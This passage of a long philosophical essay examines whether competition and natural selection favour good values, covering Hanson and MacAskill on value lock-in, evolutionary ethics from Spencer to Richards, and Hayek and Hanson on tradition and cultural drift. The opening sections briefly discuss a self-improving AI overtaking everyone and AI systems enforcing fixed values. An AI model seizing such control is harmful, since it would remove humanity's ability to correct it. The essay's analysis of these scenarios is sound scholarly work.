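Hanson had criticised an earlier version of the argument, which MacAskill made in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says the book mixes up two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid change, or competition in a stable environment might continue until the fittest values had won. In the second case, selection would have decided which values were locked in.

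Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die of old age, yet it becomes harder to maintain and people eventually replace it. A world of competing immortals is also easy to imagine. So a takeover would need some other cause. The only one Hanson considers remotely adequate is a single AI that improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he thinks that is unlikely. He thinks even a successful takeover would end in roughly a billion years, when aliens would bring competition back. Carlsmith, answering a question after his 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", guessed that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.

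MacAskill's later essay answers part of this. His AI-enforced constitution depends on reloading the original AI system to check its successors, and a city can't bring back its founders in this way. He also points out that if defence were easy, several powers could each preserve their own values without any takeover. Still, checking new systems against the original may be difficult, because today's AI systems don't keep their goals in a separate part that engineers can leave untouched while they improve the rest. The original might also have to evaluate successors far more capable than itself, in situations it had never encountered.

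Keeping values fixed could also slow a power down, as Wei Dai's objection to Christiano suggests. But a power whose successors hardly resemble it passes on little of itself. So selection would probably favour some intermediate degree of stability, and values would keep changing under competition. Today's most powerful societies are not the ones that police beliefs most strictly. This is some evidence for this view, though societies have never had the tools MacAskill describes.

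Present choices could still matter in such a world. The success of a strategy depends on what others do, so competition can have several stable outcomes, and the starting point can determine which one arises. Humans still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. People might also pass on some of their values to AI systems, as parents do to children, though they could not make any of them permanent.

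MacAskill's argument is most convincing once one power has won, because nobody can then punish it for spending heavily on stability. However, selection may have played a large part in deciding which power won. If the least cautious developer is the first to build the decisive AI, its values will be locked in.

### What control could cost

In his book, MacAskill recommends a "long reflection", in which humanity would stay safe from disaster and debate what a good future would be, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this is paradoxical, since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because any power able to limit competition between nations for that long could also impose its own values. Trying to avoid lock-in might therefore bring it about sooner.

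The worst result would be a permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states have trouble with succession. To keep up with freer rivals, they must expose their future leaders to outside influences, which may destroy their faith in the system. He thought the great dangers were political movement towards world government and any technology that helped to solve the succession problem. A singleton run by an ageless AI would combine the two. In a later essay, which Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable.

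Control could also fail through decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that large programs and legal systems become more tangled and harder to change as they age. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries keep innovating when they have many firms, but much less when a few firms dominate. A decaying world government would have no rivals ready to replace it. Hanson offers this as a risk to investigate and asks whether a very simple, modular system might avoid it.

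Decay and permanent tyranny partly exclude each other, since a government that decays badly enough will eventually fall. Hanson doubts that present forms of government could run the world for long. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a more capable form, futarchy, his own proposal for using betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. A world futarchy whose goals were to survive and to please its residents might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

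Efforts to prevent value erosion may also achieve little. Assadi measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it, minus its probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. In the illustrative calculation, if work on treaties reduced the chance of having no strong coordination from 0.6 to 0.5, the probability of an evolutionary future would fall from 0.21 to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if every evolutionary future counted as value erosion, the gain would be only 3.5 percentage points, and the work would do more harm than good if it made an equally bad tyranny 4 percentage points more likely.

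Assadi expects progress to be difficult, because the more competition shapes history, the less anyone's good decisions can change it. But the agreement on CFCs shows that competing states can sometimes restrain themselves. He suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government. Coordination would at least avoid putting all power in one place. Carlsmith warns that people who want more control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one.

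### Inevitable does not mean good

Some people think the outcome is already settled. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, for example, says AI's succession to humanity is inevitable. If such a claim were true, premise 1 would be true, but the claim would not be evidence for premise 2, that selection tends to favour what humans value. Raising the probability of an evolutionary future from 21% to 100% would not make life in it any better or worse.

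If a bad outcome were inevitable, nobody would have a duty to prevent it. But that would not be a reason to be glad of it, and people might still be able to delay it or make it less painful, as doctors do for patients they cannot cure. Bostrom suspects that some people are drawn to the idea that whatever wins deserves to win. He responds by imagining a plague that kills every mammal on Earth. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but their victory would not be good.

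## Deriving what is good from what evolution favours

Anyone who uses fitness or evolution as a moral standard has to explain why the germs' victory in Bostrom's plague would not be good, or accept that it would be, which nearly everyone rejects. Bostrom thinks few people would openly argue that fitter agents are more worthy owners of the world's resources. But philosophers and biologists have tried to base ethics on evolution since the nineteenth century, and their best arguments are much more careful than that claim.

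A writer can derive what is good from what evolution favours either by defining "good" as "more evolved" or "fitter", or by leaving the meaning of "good" alone and inferring duties from facts about evolution. Nuccetelli, in *Moral Knowledge*, distinguishes these two moves and says that evolutionary theorists now seem able to claim that they rely on neither. Sharon Street, for example, uses evolution to challenge the belief that moral truths are independent of our attitudes, an argument that doesn't require an evolutionary standard of what is good.

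### Spencer on evolution and pleasure

Herbert Spencer's *The Data of Ethics* (1879) argues that the most evolved behaviour is peaceful and helpful, and that its value depends on the pleasure it brings. People often assume instead that he thought the strong ought to crush the weak, because they mostly remember him for "survival of the fittest" and for opposing state aid to the poor.

Spencer starts from conduct, which he defines as "acts adjusted to ends". An epileptic fit isn't conduct, because it has no purpose. He considers conduct more evolved the better it achieves its ends, such as staying alive. Microscopic animals swim about at random, and ninety-nine in a hundred soon starve or get eaten. A cuttlefish can hunt, and can hide from enemies in a cloud of ink. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself and warns its herd of danger. But an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while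 doing far less, so Spencer measures the quantity of life by multiplying its length by its "breadth", meaning how much activity it contains.

Conduct also affects an animal's young and its neighbours. A hawk feeds its chicks by killing small birds, so it succeeds only when other animals fail. Spencer considers such conduct imperfectly evolved, however well the hawk hunts, because there would be more life in total if creatures could live without destroying each other. He concludes that conduct can reach the limit of its evolution only in permanently peaceful societies, where people can live fully and raise children without preventing others from doing the same. He considers conduct more evolved still if people also help one another.

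(He also ranked "civilized" people above "savages", partly because of their better food, clothes and houses, so his scale reflects some of the prejudices of his time.)

Spencer connects this scale with ethics by looking at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts well and a good umbrella keeps off the rain. Similarly, people call conduct good when it preserves life, raises healthy children and, above all, helps others to live fully. He had already described such conduct as more evolved, so he says "good" is the name we give to relatively evolved conduct.

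If Spencer had stopped there, he would have come close to defining goodness by evolution. But he adds that these judgements assume life is worth living. Anyone who thinks life is a misfortune should condemn whatever prolongs it. Spencer claims that optimists and pessimists still share a standard, since both judge life by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. His argument can be set out as follows:

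1. More evolved conduct produces more life, for the individual, its young and others.
2. Life brings more pleasure than pain.
3. Conduct is good if its total effects are more pleasurable than painful.
4. So more evolved conduct is good.

The first two premises are factual and the third is moral. The second is doubtful for animals. Spencer himself says that a cod has to lay a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. Figures like this led Ng to argue that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, although Groff and Ng later found that his model doesn't settle the question.

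By Spencer's standard, the plague would be a disaster, because it would replace animals that lead long, varied and often pleasant lives with germs that presumably feel nothing. He can say this only because he judges the outcome by pleasure and not by fitness. For the same reason, his theory doesn't require anyone to accept whatever selection produces, and he would have to condemn Bostrom's world of joyless work if competition led to it.

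### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argues that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in other terms. His test, in the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, is to take any proposed definition and ask whether the thing it describes is good. If someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire", we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and we understand what it would mean to doubt it. Moore concludes that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are different ideas.

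The same test applies to evolution. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved. The second question has an obvious answer, but two biologists who agree on every fact about evolution could still disagree about the first. Philosophers call this the open-question argument. Moore's "naturalistic fallacy" is the mistake of treating goodness as identical to some other property, such as being pleasant, normal or highly evolved.

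The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes several objections to Moore's argument. One is that the argument can reject definitions only one at a time, so a definition nobody has tried might still succeed. This objection doesn't help those who define "good" as "more evolved" or "fitter", because those definitions have already been tried.

A better objection is that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. People can use a concept without fully understanding it, so a correct definition may surprise them. A child can recognise circles for years before learning that every point on a circle is the same distance from its centre. The question about goodness may seem open only because we haven't thought about it enough.

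The usual reply is that people who accept a correct definition eventually see that it only spells out what they already meant. A child who understands the definition of a circle stops wondering whether a circle might be some other shape. But however long someone thinks about evolution, it still makes sense to ask whether a more evolved way of living is a better one. Philosophers disagree about the argument in general, but it seems strong against defining "better" as "more evolved".

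### Moore's reading of Spencer

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the next chapter of the book, Moore uses Spencer as his main example of someone who bases ethics on evolution. He admits that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would have been a clearer one. Moore points out that Spencer often uses "more evolved" as if it meant "higher", though Darwin's theory does not equate the two. Like Huxley, he notes that a cooling earth might favour species we think much lower than ourselves.

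Spencer says at the end of his second chapter that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore objects that Spencer had argued only that such conduct is more evolved, and had left out the essential step of showing that more evolved conduct is better.

Moore reads Spencer as mainly holding that pleasure is the only good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. He doesn't conclude that Spencer simply defined "good" as "more evolved", because he finds Spencer's language too loose for that and notices that the third chapter makes pleasure the test. The view that evolution is the best guide to pleasure need not involve any fallacy, but it requires proof that more evolved conduct always brings more pleasure.

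Spencer's argument doesn't provide that proof, even if all its premises are true. Suppose one population has 1,000 units of life with 1 unit of pleasure in each, and another has 200 units of life with 10 in each. The second has a fifth as much life but twice as much pleasure, so it is better if pleasure is the only good. Yet Spencer writes as if producing more life is enough to make conduct better, as long as life is pleasant on balance, which favours the first. The argument can show at most that more evolved conduct is good, and can't show that it is better than the alternatives unless the quantity of life also matters in itself, in which case pleasure isn't the only good.

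Moore also thinks Spencer is wrong that everyone accepts pleasure as the standard. Spencer argues that it would be absurd to call conduct good if its total effects were painful. Moore replies that this would show only that pain is bad and pleasure is good, and that other things might be good as well.

Moore considers it a fallacy to treat the mere fact that evolution is heading in some direction as a reason to go that way, but he accepts that people can use evolution in ethics without committing this fallacy. They might believe that evolution has brought progress so far, or that being more evolved is a reliable sign of being better, or they might use evolutionary theory to find out which aims are achievable and how to achieve them. But to believe that evolution has brought progress, people must already have some idea of what is good, and someone with a full account of what is good would hardly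 need evolution as a guide.

Moore adds that this direction may not last. Natural selection is a law in that certain conditions always produce certain results, but the rise of more complex and intelligent species is just one result, produced under particular conditions. Under other conditions, the same law would lead to degeneration or human extinction. Bostrom made much the same objection to the Panglossian view a century later.

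### Whether "good" could be like "water"

Moore assumed that if "good" and "fitter" have different meanings, they must name different properties. Many philosophers have rejected this assumption since the 1970s. People talked about water for thousands of years before scientists discovered by experiment that it is H2O. The terms "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but name the same substance. Goodness might similarly turn out to be the same property as pleasure, or even fitness, although nobody could discover this just by thinking about the words.

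The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first, from Derek Parfit, is that the concept of goodness, unlike the concept of water, has no gap for science to fill. Water is, roughly, whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and that turned out to be H2O. But being good is not a matter of having whatever other property plays a certain role.

The second reply comes from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Suppose the lakes in another world contain a different liquid that behaves just like water. When the inhabitants say their lakes contain "water", they mean their own liquid, so they don't contradict anyone who says the lakes contain no H2O. Now suppose their use of "good" depends on reproductive success, while ours depends on happiness. If they called the plague good and we called it bad, we would seem to disagree with them, but there would be no disagreement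 if each of us were only naming a different property.

Even if both replies fail, the analogy with water only makes it possible that goodness is fitness, and gives no evidence that it is. Two terms that name the same property must apply to exactly the same things, as "water" and "H2O" do, but "good" and "fit" often apply to different things. Cancer cells are fitter than healthy cells while the patient is alive, and the germs would be fitter than the mammals, but neither would be better.

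Fitness also depends on the environment in ways that seem irrelevant to value. Spiegelman's mutant RNA was fitter than the original only when the test tube contained a certain inhibitor. If goodness were fitness, an experimenter could make the mutant better than the original by adding the inhibitor. A defender might answer that goodness depends on circumstances too, since an umbrella is good only when it rains. But an umbrella is good in the sense that it serves a purpose. The germs may likewise be good at infecting mammals without it being good that they infect them.

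A defender could insist that we are wrong about the plague, just as people were once wrong to think that whales were fish. Biologists corrected that mistake by showing that whales resemble other mammals in many important ways, such as breathing air and feeding milk to their young. To correct our judgement about the plague, someone would have to show that fitness explains most other cases of goodness so well that we should change our minds about this one. Selection can explain why people value kindness and knowledge, but it can also explain jealousy and cruelty. Spencer's candidate, pleasure, explains our judgement about the plague much better, because the plague would destroy a great deal of pleasure.

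### From "is" to "ought"

Someone may try to infer duties from evolution without defining "good" in evolutionary terms. The philosopher David Hume described the difficulty with this kind of inference in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality often begin with claims about what is the case, such as claims about God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. He asked them to explain how the second kind of claim could follow from the first.

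For the plague, such an inference would be:

1. The germs are fitter than the mammals.
2. So people ought to welcome the germs' victory.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a person could accept the first statement and deny the second without contradiction. Adding the premise that people ought to welcome the victory of whatever is fitter would make the argument valid, but that premise is itself a moral claim, and nothing in biology supports it. It also applies to every contest that selection decides, so people would have to welcome the plague's victory too, which is a good reason to reject it. Weaker versions have the same problem. If people ought to accept whatever future selection produces, they ought to accept one in which the germs win.

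Hume's point has exceptions if taken literally. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that if a statement A is true, then "A or B" is true for any B. So "The germs are fitter" implies "Either the germs are fitter or people ought to welcome their victory". This conclusion contains "ought" but gives no guidance, because deriving a duty from it would require showing that the germs are not fitter, which contradicts the premise.

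Philosophers have tried to explain why the gap exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of Moore's successors followed Hume in thinking that anyone who sincerely judges a thing to be good must have some motivation to pursue it. Someone can accept a purely factual description without having any such motivation, so an argument with only descriptive premises can't produce it. Moore didn't use this explanation himself, and the gap doesn't depend on it.

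*Evolution to Autonomy* notes that people still widely accept Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and that evolutionary ethics has produced no agreed way to bridge it. But the paper questions Hume's authority because he modelled his philosophy on Newton's physics, which relativity and quantum theory have since revolutionised. This doesn't seem to answer Hume, because the difficulty is about which conclusions follow from which premises. Statements in quantum theory, like those in Newton's physics, describe what is and contain no "ought".

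Biology is still relevant to ethics despite the gap. If people ought to avoid causing needless pain, and biologists discover that crabs feel pain, then people ought to avoid needlessly hurting crabs. The discovery gives people a new duty, but only because they already accepted a moral principle that doesn't mention evolution.

### Thomas Huxley's garden

Thomas Henry Huxley rejected both the definition and the inference before Moore's book appeared. In the 1893 Oxford lecture that became *Evolution and Ethics*, he accepted that moral feelings had probably evolved. But immoral feelings had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution may explain how both arose, but it gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, he argued, learning how our sense of beauty evolved would not make a landscape any more or less beautiful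 to us.

Huxley went further and said that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", by which he mainly meant the struggle for existence. In his view, ethics requires self-restraint and helping others instead of the self-assertion that the struggle rewards. Its aim is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive" rather than the survival of the fittest. He was also attacking the extreme individualists of his day, who used natural selection to question whether a community could force its members to contribute to its upkeep.

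Many readers thought that Huxley had contradicted himself, because humans are part of nature and can hardly fight it from outside. The American philosopher John Dewey, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), a reply to the lecture, describes Huxley's clarification that one part of nature can restrain the rest, as a steam engine's governor is part of the engine but limits its speed. A gardener similarly removes the weeds that natural competition would favour, improves the soil and builds walls to protect other plants. If the gardener stops working, the walls crumble and the weeds return.

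Dewey draws a different conclusion from the garden. He argues that the gardener uses one part of nature, such as water from elsewhere, to change another, rather than fighting nature as a whole. He adds that fitness depends on the whole environment, which for humans now includes laws, habits and ideals. Dewey imagines the leader of an early tribe arguing against killing the sick and the old. The leader says that caring for them uses food the tribe needs, but teaches people to plan ahead and makes them loyal to one another, so the tribe will eventually be stronger in war. Dewey concludes that among humans the fittest, judged by all the conditions of life, are the best.

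Dewey is right that kindness can increase fitness in a society that rewards it, but by the same reasoning, cruelty can increase fitness in a society that rewards cruelty. A man who prospers in a slave-owning society by treating slaves harshly is well adapted to its laws and habits, but he isn't a good man. The tribal leader's speech has a similar weakness. If looking after the old did not help the tribe win wars, the leader would have given no reason to keep them alive, yet most people think there would still be one. And if the plague killed everyone, the germs would be the fittest under all the remaining conditions.

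Huxley, by contrast, would condemn the plague and urge people to fight it. But his advice to combat the cosmic process is too general. If facts about selection can't show that we ought to follow it, they can't show that we ought to oppose it either. Selection also produced parental affection, which we have little reason to combat. Huxley's position is more plausible if it means that we should judge the results of selection by a moral standard that doesn't come from selection, and resist only those that fall short. He didn't expect quick success, because human instincts evolved over millions of years. But people had turned a relative of the wolf into a dog that guards sheep, and he hoped they could tame some of their own instincts too.

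### Julian Huxley's direction of progress

Fifty years later, in 1943, Huxley's grandson Julian, a leading evolutionary biologist and later the first head of UNESCO, tried to reconcile evolution and ethics in a lecture in the same Oxford series. He knew that most species die out or stop improving, so he didn't treat every successful adaptation as progress. He counted only changes that gave living things more control over their environment and more independence from it, and that opened the way to further advances. He thought humans were the only species still capable of major progress, and that they could now direct it deliberately.

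He concluded from this that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake. He also thought it right to respect individuals, to help them develop as fully as possible, and to build a society that makes further progress of this kind easier.

These principles are attractive, and they give the right answer about the plague, because the germs would destroy the most advanced forms of life and end all the possibilities that humans might have realised. But Julian Huxley gets this answer by choosing some evolutionary trends and leaving out others. Parasites have often become simpler and more dependent on their hosts, and selection produced this change as much as it produced the human brain. Huxley needs a reason to treat one trend as progress and the other as a dead end. When he gives special weight to possibilities that people value for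 their own sake, he is using a standard that he didn't get from evolution.

Without that standard, the theory would count too many outcomes as good. Bostrom's society of unconscious machines would have far more control over its environment than we do, and might keep discovering new technologies forever. If control and independence were the only measures, it would be a great success. Julian Huxley could object that nobody would be there to enjoy it, but he would then be relying on the value of conscious experience, which people can recognise without knowing anything about the direction of evolution.

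Even if more evolved behaviour tends to benefit more individuals, the benefit is what makes it right, and its place in evolutionary history is at most a sign that it is right. Julian Huxley's defenders could point out that later stages of evolution have brought more concern for others, since humans can care about strangers and even other species. But if an earlier species had behaved just as kindly, its behaviour would have been just as good.

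### Richards's derivation

The most careful modern attempt to derive duties from evolution comes from the historian of science Robert Richards. He published *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* in the journal *Biology and Philosophy* in 1986, and Richards (1986) answered his critics later in the same volume. Like Darwin, he starts from the hypothesis that selection favoured families and communities whose members helped one another. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

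1. Evolution has formed human beings to act for the good of their community.
2. Acting for the good of the community is what we mean by acting morally.
3. So evolution has made human beings moral beings.
4. So each human being ought to act for the good of the community.

Richards admits that the first premise depends on evidence. If biologists showed that humans didn't evolve in this way, the argument would fail. Research can test the premise, which is an advantage over theories that use evolution only as a metaphor.

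The last step is the most doubtful. Richards defends it by pointing out that we often derive an "ought" from facts. For example, if lightning has just struck nearby, thunder ought to follow, meaning that we should expect thunder given how the world works. Similarly, given how evolution has formed people, we should expect them to help their community.

But Moore and Hume never objected to the predictive use of "ought". If we say that thunder ought to follow and it doesn't, we have only made a bad prediction. If a man watches a child drown when he could easily save her, we say that he should have saved her, even if we knew him well enough to predict that he wouldn't. The argument uses the predictive sense of "ought" to get from the third step to the fourth, but it can guide action only if "ought" has its moral sense.

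In his reply to critics, Richards offers another defence. Every argument needs rules of inference as well as premises. Modus ponens, for example, lets us conclude B from "A" and "If A, then B". Richards suggests that humans have evolved to reason with moral rules as well as logical ones. One moral rule takes us from "This action enhances the community good" to "I ought to do it". On this view, someone who sees a child drowning and concludes "I ought to try saving this child" has reasoned validly without an additional moral premise.

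This ingenious argument correctly shows that we can't require every rule of reasoning to appear as a premise. If we did, we would need another rule to apply that premise, and so on without end. But the fact that people evolved to reason a certain way doesn't make the reasoning valid. People also tend to expect a coin to land tails after a run of heads. Even if that tendency had evolved, it would still be a mistake, and we would correct it with probability theory. Modus ponens is a good rule because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever its evolutionary history.

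Humans may well have evolved other practical rules, such as one that leads from "He insulted my family" to "I ought to hurt him". If rules were valid because they evolved, this one would be as valid as the rule about drowning children. Richards could reject it because it doesn't serve the community, but he would be using concern for the community to judge which evolved rules are good. That concern would be the basis of his ethics, and evolution would only explain why people have it.

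The philosopher Alan Gewirth, who replied to Richards in the same journal, raised what he called the problem of specificity. A moral theory has to support particular duties against their opposites. Humans with the same evolutionary history have defended both equality and slavery, so an explanation that covers both positions can't show which is right.

"The good of the community" is just as vague. Richards doesn't say how large the community is, or how to divide benefits among its members. On Bowles's account, altruism may have spread partly because it helped groups to win wars and take their neighbours' land. If evolution formed us to serve communities of that kind, the argument might support conquest. We could avoid this by including all humans, or all conscious beings, in the community. That would be a great moral improvement, but we would need a moral reason to make it, since our sympathies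 didn't evolve to reach that far.

Richards also argues that if it is a fallacy to rely on facts about what people judge, every moral theory involves it. The justification for any theory has to end somewhere, usually in judgements that thoughtful people accept. Richards is right that every moral theory needs a starting point. But a philosopher who relies on the judgement that we should save drowning children treats it as true, without inferring its truth from the fact that people evolved to make it.

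The plague is not a counterexample to Richards's theory, because fighting it would serve the good of the human community. His theory bases duties on the dispositions that evolution has already given us, not on which side wins. This makes it much more plausible than a theory based on fitness. But it also means that the theory can't be used to argue that we should accept the future selection produces, because it implies that we should defend our community if fitter rivals threaten it.

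Richards's argument also runs into difficulty if evolution changes what people care about. Suppose severe competition gradually produced people who cared only about themselves. On his account, they would no longer have a duty to help others, because evolution would no longer have formed them to do so. He might reply that they would no longer be moral beings at all. But most of us would think something had gone wrong when they lost their concern for others, and we can't explain why by using a standard that changes along with that concern.

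### Four projects under one name

Many disputes about evolutionary ethics arise because people use one name for several different projects. In an essay on the biologist E. O. Wilson's proposal to make ethics part of biology, *Four Ways of "Biologicizing" Ethics* (1993), the philosopher Philip Kitcher separated these:

- explaining how people came to have moral concepts and make moral judgements
- using biological facts, together with moral principles people already accept, to reach new moral conclusions
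- settling what morality is, including whether it contains any objective truths
- deriving new fundamental moral principles from biology.

Kitcher has no objection in principle to the first two projects, although he thinks Wilson's explanations of moral behaviour are too simple. The third requires philosophical argument as well as biology, and the fourth has to bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". He objects to treating success in one project as success in another. For example, a good explanation of why parents love their children doesn't show that they ought to, let alone provide a new standard for judging everything else.

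The plague illustrates the difference. Biologists could explain why people fear disease, which is part of the first project. As part of the second, they could find out how the germs spread, and anyone who already thinks that mass death is bad could use this to decide on quarantines and vaccines. Someone could argue that people should let the germs win because they are fitter only as part of the fourth project, and the argument would need a principle that no biological discovery provides.

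Someone could still adopt that principle as a basic assumption and welcome the plague without contradicting themselves. A defender might also say that the plague is an unfair example because germs have no minds, and that we would feel differently about fitter beings who were wise and happy.

Many people would feel differently if such beings gradually took humanity's place without harming anyone, even if they were exactly as much fitter than us as the germs were than the mammals. Their success might seem welcome, or at least much less bad than the plague. The fitness advantage is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. We would be responding to the new beings' wisdom and happiness, and to the fact that nobody had to suffer for them to exist.

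## Survival as evidence that a way of life is good

Fitness could be a sign of goodness even if it isn't what makes something good, and Moore allowed for this possibility. Someone who holds this view can agree that the plague's victory would be terrible and still think that a custom which has lasted a thousand years probably has some merit. The best-known version of the argument is in the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). Robin Hanson has since used similar reasoning to argue that modern values are going wrong.

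### Customs that nobody designed

Arguing against socialism, Hayek claimed that people can cooperate with millions of strangers only because they follow rules about property, honesty, contracts, trade and privacy. Nobody designed these rules as a system, and few who follow them could explain how they work. People tend to dislike them, because human instincts evolved in small bands whose members knew one another and shared the same aims. Hayek says people hardly chose the rules; "rather, these constraints selected us". In his account, the rules spread anyway because the groups that followed them had more surviving children and took in more outsiders.

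A rule that spread in this way may carry knowledge its followers cannot state. Hayek's main example is the market. When the price of wheat rises, a baker uses less of it without having to know that a harvest has failed on another continent. Hayek thought no planner could collect all this scattered information, so a government that replaced the market with something that seemed fairer would lose an advantage it didn't know it had.

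*Tradition is smarter than you are* recounts a less political example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Cassava is a staple food in much of the tropics, but badly prepared roots slowly poison the people who eat them. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the pulp for days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves some cyanide, and the harm can take years to appear. A cook who only boiled the roots would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, so the custom is a better guide than the cook's own experiments.

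Hayek accepts that people may use reason to examine, criticise and reject traditions, as long as they do so cautiously and piece by piece. He also denies that whatever survives is good, since cockroaches have survived too. He claims that returning to the morals of the small band would condemn much of humanity to poverty and death. This argument relies on the ordinary judgement that poverty and death are bad, so Hayek doesn't need survival as a moral standard.

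### What a custom's survival can show

The strength of survival as evidence depends on how often groups fail. Suppose a group with a useful custom has a 95% chance of lasting a century, while a group with a useless one has an 80% chance. After ten centuries, about 60% of the groups with the useful custom remain, compared with about 11% of the others. Learning that a group and its custom have lasted that long should therefore multiply the odds that the custom is useful by about 5.6. But if life becomes so safe that both kinds of group have a 99% chance of lasting a century, survival is no evidence that the custom is useful, because it is equally likely either way.

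Hayek's argument therefore holds only if groups compete, so that those with worse customs shrink, disappear or copy their neighbours. There must also be many groups. If only a few compete and the winner happens to have iron weapons, its marriage customs will spread too, whether or not those customs helped it win. Finally, the environment has to stay much the same, because a custom that protected people from famine may be useless once they can import food.

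At most, survival shows that a custom helped a group to last and grow. Slavery and conquest did this for thousands of years. A group that seizes its neighbours' land and forces them to work on it may grow quickly, however miserable the slaves are. *The Evolution of the Market* argues that success at replicating is not an adequate reason to leave something alone, and describes how Hayek tries to answer this objection by appealing to selection between groups. His answer deals with customs that spread despite harming the groups that have them, but not with customs that benefit a group while harming outsiders. Competition between groups can favour customs of the second kind, just as it may have favoured altruism among warriors.

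Hayek's account of how better rules spread is one of his most criticised ideas, according to Douglas Glen Whitman's *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*. One weakness is that Hayek never made fully clear whether these rules spread because outsiders adopt them willingly or because the groups that have them conquer others. If people can see how two groups live and choose to join one, their choice is some evidence that life there is better, at least for people like them, whereas conquest shows only that the conquerors were stronger.

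Econlib's *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists* describes a bolder version of the argument from the biologists Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying, who say we should presume that any burdensome, long-lasting tradition is adaptive. They recommend treating it like Chesterton's fence, which nobody should remove before finding out why it is there. Investigating first is sensible, but presuming that the tradition is adaptive goes too far. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, causing terrible pain and disability. A family that stopped on its own risked being unable to find its daughter a husband, so the custom could persist even if everyone would have been better off stopping together.

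Tradition seems to deserve most trust when people agree on the aim and the custom is a way of achieving it, as with customs for preparing cassava, since everyone who eats it wants to avoid being poisoned. Tradition deserves much less trust when the custom determines whose interests count, because the people who lost out may have had no influence on whether the custom survived.

Hayek judged customs largely by whether they let a population grow. The market societies he defended no longer have enough children to replace themselves, which also weakens his conclusion by his own standard. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that the morality of these societies has maladaptive tendencies, and that Hayek underestimated how much groups depend on the tribal goals he dismissed.

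### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks the problem goes well beyond markets. He set out his argument in a 2024 essay, "Beware Cultural Drift", which he discussed that April on The Jim Rutt Show (*EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*). His fullest short statement is the post *Our Big Oops*, which compares culture to a car. A car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed and the bends ahead. Similarly, a culture stays adaptive only if it has enough variety and selection to correct mistakes as fast as they arise.

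Hanson argues that cultures faced strong selection three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change, and its population doubled only about once in a thousand years. War, famine and disease were frequent, so neighbours soon replaced a culture that picked up harmful habits. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into what Hanson calls a single elite world culture. Because of wealth and peace, cultures now hardly ever die. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change society's values for reasons that have little to do with whether the society will last.

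Hayek's argument, too, requires variety, competition and a stable environment. Hanson makes an exception for technology and business methods, because firms still try many different things and many of them fail. He worries about norms that one person can hardly change alone, such as norms about what earns respect.

He expects such norms to drift at random, but also to move back towards the habits of foragers, which farming societies had left behind under harsher conditions. The signs he lists include that people travel more, have more free time and more sexual partners, and favour democracy, while they fight, work and worship less and have fewer children. Most people would welcome several of these changes. Less war and more democracy may or may not help a culture to last, but hardly anyone values them for that reason.

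The argument also depends on an analogy with biology. As *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs it, evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within them, and the same is true of cultures. Biologists dispute the claim about species, and many think that selection among individuals produces most adaptation.

Selection between whole modern societies is weak, but habits still compete for people's attention, and the small family has won that competition almost everywhere. Some of Hanson's readers therefore think "drift" is the wrong diagnosis. They think some habits spread because people readily copy them, even though the people who do so pass on fewer of their genes. If they are right, changing what people admire may help more than restoring competition between societies.

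### Falling birth rates

Hanson suggests that drift may also explain rising mental illness, drug addiction and overcomplicated laws, but he considers fertility the most plausible case. It is the easiest to connect with survival. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. In *The Luxury of Children*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2026) says that the world fell below its replacement rate in 2025, and he expects the population to peak around 2055. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) also concludes that humanity is probably below replacement by 2026. Wars and epidemics have reduced the population before, but this would be the first decline caused by people's choices about family size.

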